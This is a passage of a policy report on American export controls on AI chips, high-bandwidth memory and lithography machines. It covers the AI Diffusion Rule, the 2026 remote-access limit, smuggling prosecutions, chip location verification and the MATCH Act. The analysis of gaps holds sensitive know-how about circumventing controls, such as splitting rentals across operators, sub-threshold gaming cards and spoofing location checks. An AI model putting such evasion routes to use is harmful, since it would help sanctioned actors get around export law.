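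BIS exempted most consumer products. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers is exempt if it scores below 4,800. Above that score, the exporter has to notify BIS before shipping the chip to China. This requirement affected a few powerful gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

### Memory and machines

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but a chip can also lose time waiting for data. The H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory. If a model fills the memory and uses every parameter for each token, the chip cannot give one user more than about 42 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic units are.

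AI chips get this reading speed from high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. A Chinese company that can get its processors made in China may therefore still depend on foreign memory.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It controls memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to memory made in South Korean factories.

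The wider aim was to slow China's effort to build a chip industry that does not need foreign suppliers. BIS had seen China respond to the earlier controls by financing its own toolmakers and building more chip factories. BIS then controlled more types of chipmaking machines, extended its foreign direct product rules to some machines made outside the United States, and put Chinese chip factories and toolmakers on the Entity List. It also confirmed that a key for unlocking controlled software needs the same license as the software, which affects the American programs that Chinese engineers use to design chips.

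### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025 most of the world could buy American AI chips without a license. A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Policy for the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom | Generally unrestricted |
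| Middle | All other countries | Licenses up to a national quota |
| Bottom | About two dozen countries under arms embargo, including China and Russia | Effectively none |

BIS measured the quotas in TPP, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 50,000 H100s, enough to train several models of the size discussed in the previous section at once. Companies in the middle tier could buy beyond the quota if BIS approved their data centers and they met conditions on security and access.

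The rule would also have introduced the first American export control on model weights, which are a model's parameters. It covered the models trained with the most computing power and exempted open-weight ones.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the rule as a way to keep the world's AI on "American rails". Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries. The security conditions were more directly related to protecting infrastructure than the chip limits, because they would have made some foreign data centers harder to break into.

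The rule angered some companies and allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rest faced limits that their neighbors did not. Several American technology firms complained that the rule hurt their business without addressing the security problem, although other AI companies supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* contrasts the "simple line drawn around China" in earlier rules with this one, which also controlled where buyers could put the chips and how they had to secure them.

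Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule but left the controls from 2022 to 2024 in place.

Writing a replacement took much longer. BIS sent one to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The Biden rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in the same document that restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centers. In that document, BIS noted that the Biden rule "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

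### What the government says the controls are for

The main justification for the controls has been China's military power since the beginning. In October 2022 BIS said it was restricting China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for surveillance and intelligence work. It said China was using these computers to design missiles, plan operations and jam radar. BIS did not mention cyberattacks or critical infrastructure in its opening statement of reasons.

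The mention of intelligence is the closest link to the break-ins described earlier. Spies who steal phone records in bulk, as Salt Typhoon did, need computers to sort through them. But a chip shortage at that stage would only make the stolen data less useful, since the hackers would already be inside the network.

The October 2023 rule lists cyberattacks last among eight military uses for the most advanced AI models, after uses such as missile guidance and automatic target recognition. Six months later, BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) explained the purpose of the controls again and listed only military uses and surveillance. In December 2024 BIS gave hacking more weight, writing that high-bandwidth memory could help AI "support powerful offensive cyber operations". The White House used the same phrase for the AI Diffusion Rule a month later.

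None of these statements of purpose singles out power grids, water systems or telecom networks for protection, although BIS had a legal basis for doing so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 says the United States should control goods for use in deliberately disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as in weapons proliferation, terrorism and military programs that pose a threat. In the December 2024 rule, BIS relied instead on the provisions about military programs, weapons proliferation and human rights.

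One company objected even to the military case for export controls, telling BIS that China's military mostly uses older chips that China can make itself, so the controls would have little effect on it. BIS accepted that this could be true of some weapons but replied that China needs advanced chips for hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons.

The limits also serve the military purpose better than they protect against hackers. BIS set them to catch chips useful for training very large models and deliberately left out consumer products. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a score just under 4,800 needs no license under these rules, and 42 such cards could hold the trillion-parameter model from the previous section. They would run it more slowly than thirteen H100s because they lack the fast links between chips, but a patient hacking team with a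 single target could still use them.

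## How do chips and computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies also use chips far above the American limits. They can rent chips located in other countries, buy them from smugglers, or design their own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS tried to close all three routes with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). Renting is the hardest to police at a border because the chips never enter China.

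### Renting chips in another country

A customer with remote access uses chips in somebody else's data center over the internet, sending data and programs and getting results back while the operator keeps the hardware. Training doesn't require a nearby data center or a fast connection, because engineers move the data once and the job then runs for weeks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained their models on rented Nvidia chips there and planned to take the results home.

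In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider ships nothing to the user, so on this view no export takes place. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips could therefore rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Import figures alone do not show how many of those chips served Chinese customers, served local customers or were smuggled on to China.

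For about a year, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy chips for their own data centers abroad. BIS had required licenses for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 2023, but when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips these subsidiaries received in the meantime. BIS did not order data centers to stop using those chips.

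### A limit of 12 million TPP

Since 19 November, a seller needs a license to send controlled AI chips to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the center gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

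An H100 scores 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. The National Law Review article gives the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
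| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is less than half of what one customer could have bought each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. It also covers small installations. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 95 eight-H100 servers draw only about one megawatt, excluding cooling.

This limit is a serious obstacle for a company training a large model. With 757 H100s, the training run of 10²⁵ operations described earlier would take just over two years, instead of three months with 6,400. The limit would hardly affect hackers, because 757 chips could run about 90 attacks a day of the kind that solved the Zero Energy test network. A state hacking team could therefore rent all the computing power it needs without the seller or the operator having to apply for a license.

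A tenant might try to stay under the limit by dividing its work among several sites, but BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a physical or digital connection. If a Chinese company used several sites for one training run, they would probably count as linked. The company could more easily run separate copies of a finished model on chips rented from unrelated operators, since the copies do not need to communicate.

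The rule has two other large gaps. Operators may exceed the limit for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products and content on shopping and social media sites, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The customer must use the chips only for that purpose, but the same chips can train a language model, and BIS cannot tell from a report whether they are being used that way. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia, for example, though American authorities have direct power over the operator there.

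### Checking the customer's customers

Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips usually know who buys their hardware, but they now also have to find out who rents it. BIS expects a seller to obtain the data center's own customer checks, including checks on whether anyone based in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. BIS included control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies could not avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses.

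If an operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a reason to ask questions, whereas under an ordinary knowledge test they could benefit from not asking.

The checks can extend further. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents its chips to a Singaporean start-up, which uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts this as computing power for the Beijing company. BIS also counts chips that a foreign customer uses to provide models to Chinese companies. Taken literally, this could cover a European firm that sells an AI service to Chinese businesses, if the service uses enough chips.

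The rule also affects chips that operators already own. If an operator starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers who need no license at the time of sale must warn their customers about this requirement.

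Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. American companies' foreign data centers are not exempt. The rule is in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so BIS could still revise it before the license deadline.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

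Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology but has no provision on renting out computing power. WilmerHale points out that BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control such rentals, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November.

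BIS responds that it is regulating hardware according to its use, as it already does for chips that go into Chinese supercomputers. This is convincing when a company ships new servers to a data center that it knows will serve Chinese tenants, because the company is exporting hardware and knows its purpose. It is less convincing when BIS demands a license from a foreign operator for chips that arrived lawfully years ago and have not moved. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition operators would be exempt from if they received a license during the 90-day period.

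BIS also claims that part of the ban has applied since October 2023. Its rule from that month restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets this to include chips in a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. The National Law Review article treats this as a retroactive ban, because companies had good reason to think such rentals were legal. BIS could reply that its 2009 and 2014 advice concerned the service, while its 2023 rule concerns the sale of the hardware. But if BIS held that view in 2023, it could have told companies then.

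A court may never settle the matter. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Most foreign operators also have a reason to comply, because they will want to buy the next generation of American chips.

### Smuggled chips

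Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a country where sales face fewer restrictions, lie about where the servers are going, and send them on to China. The courts have seen several large cases:

- **Texas:** The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.
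- **Singapore:** In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved servers worth about $390 million, which Singapore's law minister said had gone to Malaysia.
- **New York:** In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China, and that the group had shown inspectors dummy servers. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

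Researchers have to use press reports, court records and other public traces to estimate how many chips are smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If these were all H100s, 10,000 would be enough for one training run of the size described above, and 140,000 would be enough for about twenty at once.

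If the allegations in the New York case are true, the low figure is probably too low for later years. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million in servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 8,000 to 14,000 chips through one network.

BIS has brought its own cases, mostly over chipmaking equipment and software. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). It had sent machines to South Korea for assembly and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a license. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million after shipping sensors and car software to Huawei for four years.

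The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Such a fine deters a company only if BIS catches enough offenders. For example, if illegal sales earn a 30 percent profit, BIS would have to catch more than 15 percent of them for the expected fine to exceed the profit. The threat of prison helps deter individuals.

Some of the technology has reached military users. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred chip design technology to organizations that develop supercomputers for China's military. *Reuters* reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities were buying Nvidia chips through public tenders, mostly in small batches. Small batches can be enough for military purposes, as the hacking calculation earlier in this report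 came to only thirteen chips. Smugglers are also less likely to lose a shipment of thirteen chips than one of ten thousand.

The best-known unresolved case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. In November 2026 The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. These allegations could describe either of two activities. Sending chips to China without a license was illegal throughout, but renting them to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia was lawful according to the advice BIS had given until then.

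### Which countries now need licenses?

To make smuggling harder, BIS now requires a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, so officials can examine buyers before the chips leave. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The government may need this power soon, because smugglers can set up a buyer in another country faster than BIS can write a rule.

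Law firms disagree on whether the United Arab Emirates is on the list. WilmerHale and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) list five new destinations, while Holland & Knight adds the Emirates. BIS's July 2026 Federal Register text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), largely resolves this. BIS moved the Emirates into a group of close partners that normally need no license for AI chips, but kept its license requirement and exempted only the government and approved companies.

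Chip exports to the Emirates therefore require a license, as they did before November. At the time of the July change, BIS enforced the requirement through the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license provision, which was still in the regulations. When BIS deleted that provision in November, it needed separate wording for the Emirates, which probably explains why Holland & Knight lists the country as new.

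The Dubai company in the earlier example still needs a license for its H100 server unless BIS has approved it. The exemption covers government agencies, but not state-owned companies. It also covers certain American AI companies and two Emirati ones. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. All of them must still obey the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

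### Checking where a chip is

A BIS license specifies where a chip is supposed to go. Officials mostly visit data centers to check where it is, and the dummy servers in the New York case show how such visits could fail. Chips could instead report their own location.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back:

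greatest possible distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an operator says its chips are in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away, or 750 if part of the route uses radio, which carries signals faster than fiber. Either way, it cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds to respond over fiber.

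A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a distant chip cannot appear to be close. A chip that has not been smuggled can seem too far away if the network is busy, but the server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer. The method also needs servers in the right places, because response times to a server in Singapore could not show whether a chip was in northern Vietnam or across the border in southern China.

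Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer location checks from a computer in Johor while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect a chip from the internet, but officials would then see that it had stopped responding and know which buyer to question. The system would not cover older chips without suitable software or security features.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described this approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. *Reuters* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since built a version of it, software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Because the software is optional, customers who plan to smuggle chips are unlikely to install it.

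The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks on controlled chips mandatory. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, and exporters would have to report chips found in unauthorized locations. Its supporters could attach it to the annual defense bill, as Congress did with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing hidden controls, so Nvidia could lose customers if the checks become mandatory.

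Location checks would do nothing about renting. A chip in Johor that works all day for a company in Beijing would pass every test.

### Chinese designs from foreign factories

Chinese companies may have gained more computing power by ordering chips from foreign factories than by smuggling. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found a processor made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had already stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

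In March 2025 the think tank CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors. The Ascend 910B, which uses one of them, has about a third of the raw arithmetic performance of an H100. If Huawei could have used them all, they would have matched more than 600,000 H100s on that measure, over four times the median estimate for smuggled chips in 2024. Huawei would have had fewer working chips because it also needed high-bandwidth memory and some processors fail during packaging.

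BIS tightened its checks on factories in January 2025. In November 2026, it gave them fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a controlled AI chip. Factories and packaging companies now need a license to ship certain powerful chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, according to Holland & Knight.

Designers can qualify as authorized only if their headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of partner countries. Israel belongs to neither group, so Israeli designers need individual approval.

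### Can BIS enforce all this?

BIS has few resources for this task. Congress gave it about $191 million in 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The penalty from Applied Materials alone was larger than either year's budget, which also has to pay for controls on other goods, from machine tools to firearms. In early 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five new license destinations.

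Its cases also take a long time. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026, when the Chinese buyer had owned the machines for about four years. AI chips lose much of their value in that time. A penalty can discourage future sellers, but it does not recover the computing power.

The November rule adds license applications, monthly reports and data center reviews around the world. BIS has shifted much of the investigation to sellers by presuming that they know about forbidden uses when a data center refuses to answer. That makes sense for an agency with few inspectors, but small resellers have less to lose than large companies such as Nvidia, and they can close down and reopen under another name.

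BIS could catch more smuggling if it compared records that are hard to falsify consistently. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Ten thousand H100s in working servers draw about 13 megawatts at full load. If a data center has imported that many and never draws more than three megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else.

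## What have allied governments agreed to do?

BIS controls most AI chips on its own authority through the foreign direct product rule, but it has less control over chipmaking machines. ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and each applies to its own government for export licenses. When BIS extended the rule to foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls.

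In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on export controls for chipmaking machines, but they never published it. Each government then wrote licensing rules that companies must obey, but no treaty obliges the governments to keep those rules. Many allied governments have also signed the Pax Silica declarations on AI supply chains, which create no legal duties.

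### Why lithography decides who can make advanced chips

Factories build a chip layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern, add material and inspect the result. Physics limits how fine a line the lithography machine can print in one exposure:

narrowest line = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

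The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can focus. Factories do somewhat worse than this limit in practice.

| Machine | Wavelength (nanometers) | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line in one exposure (nanometers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), immersion type | 193 | 1.35 | About 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | About 10 |

An immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it focus a wider cone of light than it could through air. It is the best kind of DUV machine, but EUV machines use light with a wavelength fourteen times shorter.

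Names such as "7-nanometer" are marketing labels. The finest wires in a 7-nanometer chip are about 20 nanometers wide, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure but a DUV machine cannot. A factory without EUV must split the pattern across several masks and expose the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made 7-nanometer chips this way with DUV machines it had already imported, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*.

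Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the ones before it. Suppose every exposure spoils one percent of the chips. If a chip has ten fine layers that need one exposure each, about 90 percent survive. If each layer needs four exposures, only about 67 percent survive, and the machines spend four times as long on those layers. Multiple patterning also wears the machines out faster, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"* points out, so the factory needs more maintenance.

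China has good substitutes for some of the other machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges Chinese etching and deposition machines (deposition adds thin layers of material) to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require. Chinese lithography is much further behind. VietTimes reports that by early 2026 China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML, while its own industry could make about five a year. Replacing them at that rate would take almost 70 years, although output would presumably grow.

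EUV machines are even harder to copy. They produce their light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, and they steer it with extremely smooth mirrors because glass absorbs it. ASML gets the lasers from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies.

### Which machines the Netherlands and Japan control

The Dutch government has never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China. ASML had a customer there, but in 2019 the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to withhold the license. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar calls this "the single most important chokepoint" in the technology competition between the United States and China. American officials have said they suspect EUV technology reached China anyway but have not produced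 evidence, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

In September 2023, the Dutch government began to require export licenses for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the government partly revoked a license for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i a few months later, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export licensing requirement to two older models of ASML's lithography machines. This tightened the controls less than it appeared to, because the United States already required licenses for them. ASML (2024) explained that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, and the Dutch thereby regained the decision over these exports.

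| ASML machine | Type | License for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| All EUV models | EUV | Dutch license required, and the government has approved none |
| NXT:2000i and newer | Immersion DUV | Dutch, since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Immersion DUV | American for some factories from late 2023; Dutch since September 2024 |
| NXT:1965i | Immersion DUV | Outside the Dutch requirement |

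Moolenaar worries that the NXT:1965i is a gap in the controls. In April 2026, after reports that ASML planned to ship certain advanced lithography machines to China by the end of the year, he asked the US secretary of state to press the Dutch to treat the NXT:1965i at least as strictly as the NXT:1980i.

The Dutch government decides each application to export advanced chipmaking equipment separately. Its announcement *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the requirement "is not an export ban". The requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, and since April 2025 it has also covered some measuring and inspection machines. Both the 2024 announcement and *Klever* (2025), which announced the April expansion, justify the controls by the part that advanced chips can play in military applications, and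 neither mentions power grids or telecom networks.

Japan controls more kinds of chipmaking machine than the Netherlands. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began requiring export licenses for 23 items on 23 July 2023. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the Japanese plan included all immersion lithography machines, whereas the Dutch rule leaves some out. In early 2025 the ministry published a draft that would add 21 more items, some of them for quantum computing, according to Market Access Map.

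The Japanese rules do not name China either. Exporters need a license for every destination, though the procedure is simpler for 42 countries and territories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also notes that the controls apply regardless of destination, despite reports that Japan was targeting China. A Japanese or Dutch official can therefore approve an export to a Chinese factory even where an American official would have instructions to refuse it.

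### Gaps between the rules

American controls on chipmaking machines depend heavily on the buyer. They bar sales to named companies and to factories that make advanced chips, and they forbid American companies to service machines at those factories. If Dutch or Japanese officials approve such a sale or do not require a license for it, a Chinese factory can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron what it cannot buy from Applied Materials.

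Five companies dominate the market for these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML, and Tokyo Electron. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese buyers lawfully spent $38 billion with the five, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. This was nearly 39 percent of the companies' total sales and 66 percent more than in 2022, implying that Chinese buyers spent about $23 billion that year. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling by factories that expected tighter controls, and many of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

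The committee wanted the allies to ban sales to China as a whole. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, explained that China uses front companies to get around the existing "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). A buyer can also easily misuse a chipmaking machine after a lawful sale. If a chipmaker has one factory for older chips and another for advanced ones, an exporter can check where it delivers a machine but has little control over whether the chipmaker later moves it.

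### Repairing machines already in China

According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' factories full-time to calibrate the machines they have sold, carry out preventive maintenance and replace parts. For example, the laser that produces a DUV machine's light wears out, and an engineer has to install a new one. The replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

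American companies may not service chipmaking equipment at advanced Chinese factories, and Washington has long wanted its allies to adopt the same restriction. Fortune (2024) reported in September that the Dutch government was planning some limits on servicing. The published Dutch rules still allow servicing and repair in China, according to Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. But CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken significant, often discreet steps to limit both sales and servicing at advanced factories. If so, their restrictions go beyond their published rules, perhaps because quiet restrictions are less likely to provoke China.

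Experts disagree about how much a complete ban on servicing chipmaking machines would hurt. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk is more cautious, because most of the engineers are Chinese employees or subcontractors whom the factories could hire directly. Parts would be a bigger problem than labor. Chinese companies such as Beijing RSLaser could supply some of them, and unauthorized makers already copy others. Etching and deposition lines could probably keep running with Chinese replacements, but nobody knows how long the lithography machines would last.

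### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would direct the US government to persuade its allies to adopt controls as strict as its own, and to impose American controls on their companies if they refuse. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Ricketts introduced a Senate version the same month with another Republican and two Democrats.

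The process has three stages:

- American officials ask allied governments that supply these machines to adopt the controls. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) calls for "countrywide controls" on the machines, in place of bans on named buyers. It also calls for licenses, with a policy of denial, for exports to certain facilities and for servicing there.
- After 150 days the government decides whether diplomacy has worked. It can extend the deadline by up to 90 days under certain conditions, as Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, explains.
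- If talks have failed, and more delay would materially undermine national security, the Commerce Department must restrict the foreign companies' sales itself.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the longest extension on 28 August.

The Commerce Department would use the foreign direct product rule for the last step, and a company that ignored the rule could face fines or lose its American suppliers. BIS already claims this power but has chosen not to use it against the Dutch and Japanese. The bill would require BIS to use it by a deadline.

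The bill would also limit the president. BIS wrote the existing controls on machines, so a later administration could relax them, but it could not repeal an act of Congress. ChinaTalk considers this one of the bill's main effects because the Trump administration has not substantively updated the machine controls since taking office and has considered loosening controls more broadly.

The bill's sponsors have attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, had agreed the day before. The defense bill still needs to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* says a confrontation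 is possible with President Trump, who wants to keep trade relations with China calm.

The negotiators softened the servicing provision so that companies would need American permission to service the restricted machines, rather than facing an outright ban. BIS could then approve some repairs and refuse others. The change helps ASML more than it helps the Dutch government, which objects mainly to American officials making the decision.

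### The allies' objections

The Dutch government agrees that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology are a security concern, according to its trade minister's written answers to parliament in June 2026 (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). The minister objects to American law governing Dutch exports because, in his view, each country is responsible for its own legislation. He also points out that EU law on goods with both civilian and military uses requires a country-neutral policy and a separate decision on every application. The MATCH Act would instead require a presumption of refusal for a list of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

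The Dutch government's tone has sharpened since. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on preventing the bill from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill extremely imprudent and unnecessary and plans to write to Congress, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*. European officials fear that they will be too late, and that the law could also affect Zeiss and Trumpf.

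ASML expects 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, about €9 billion according to Euronext, down from 29 percent in 2025. Its chief financial officer argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. Supporters of the restrictions reply that American companies have already given up this business. ChinaTalk notes that servicing in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, while American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same work at advanced factories there.

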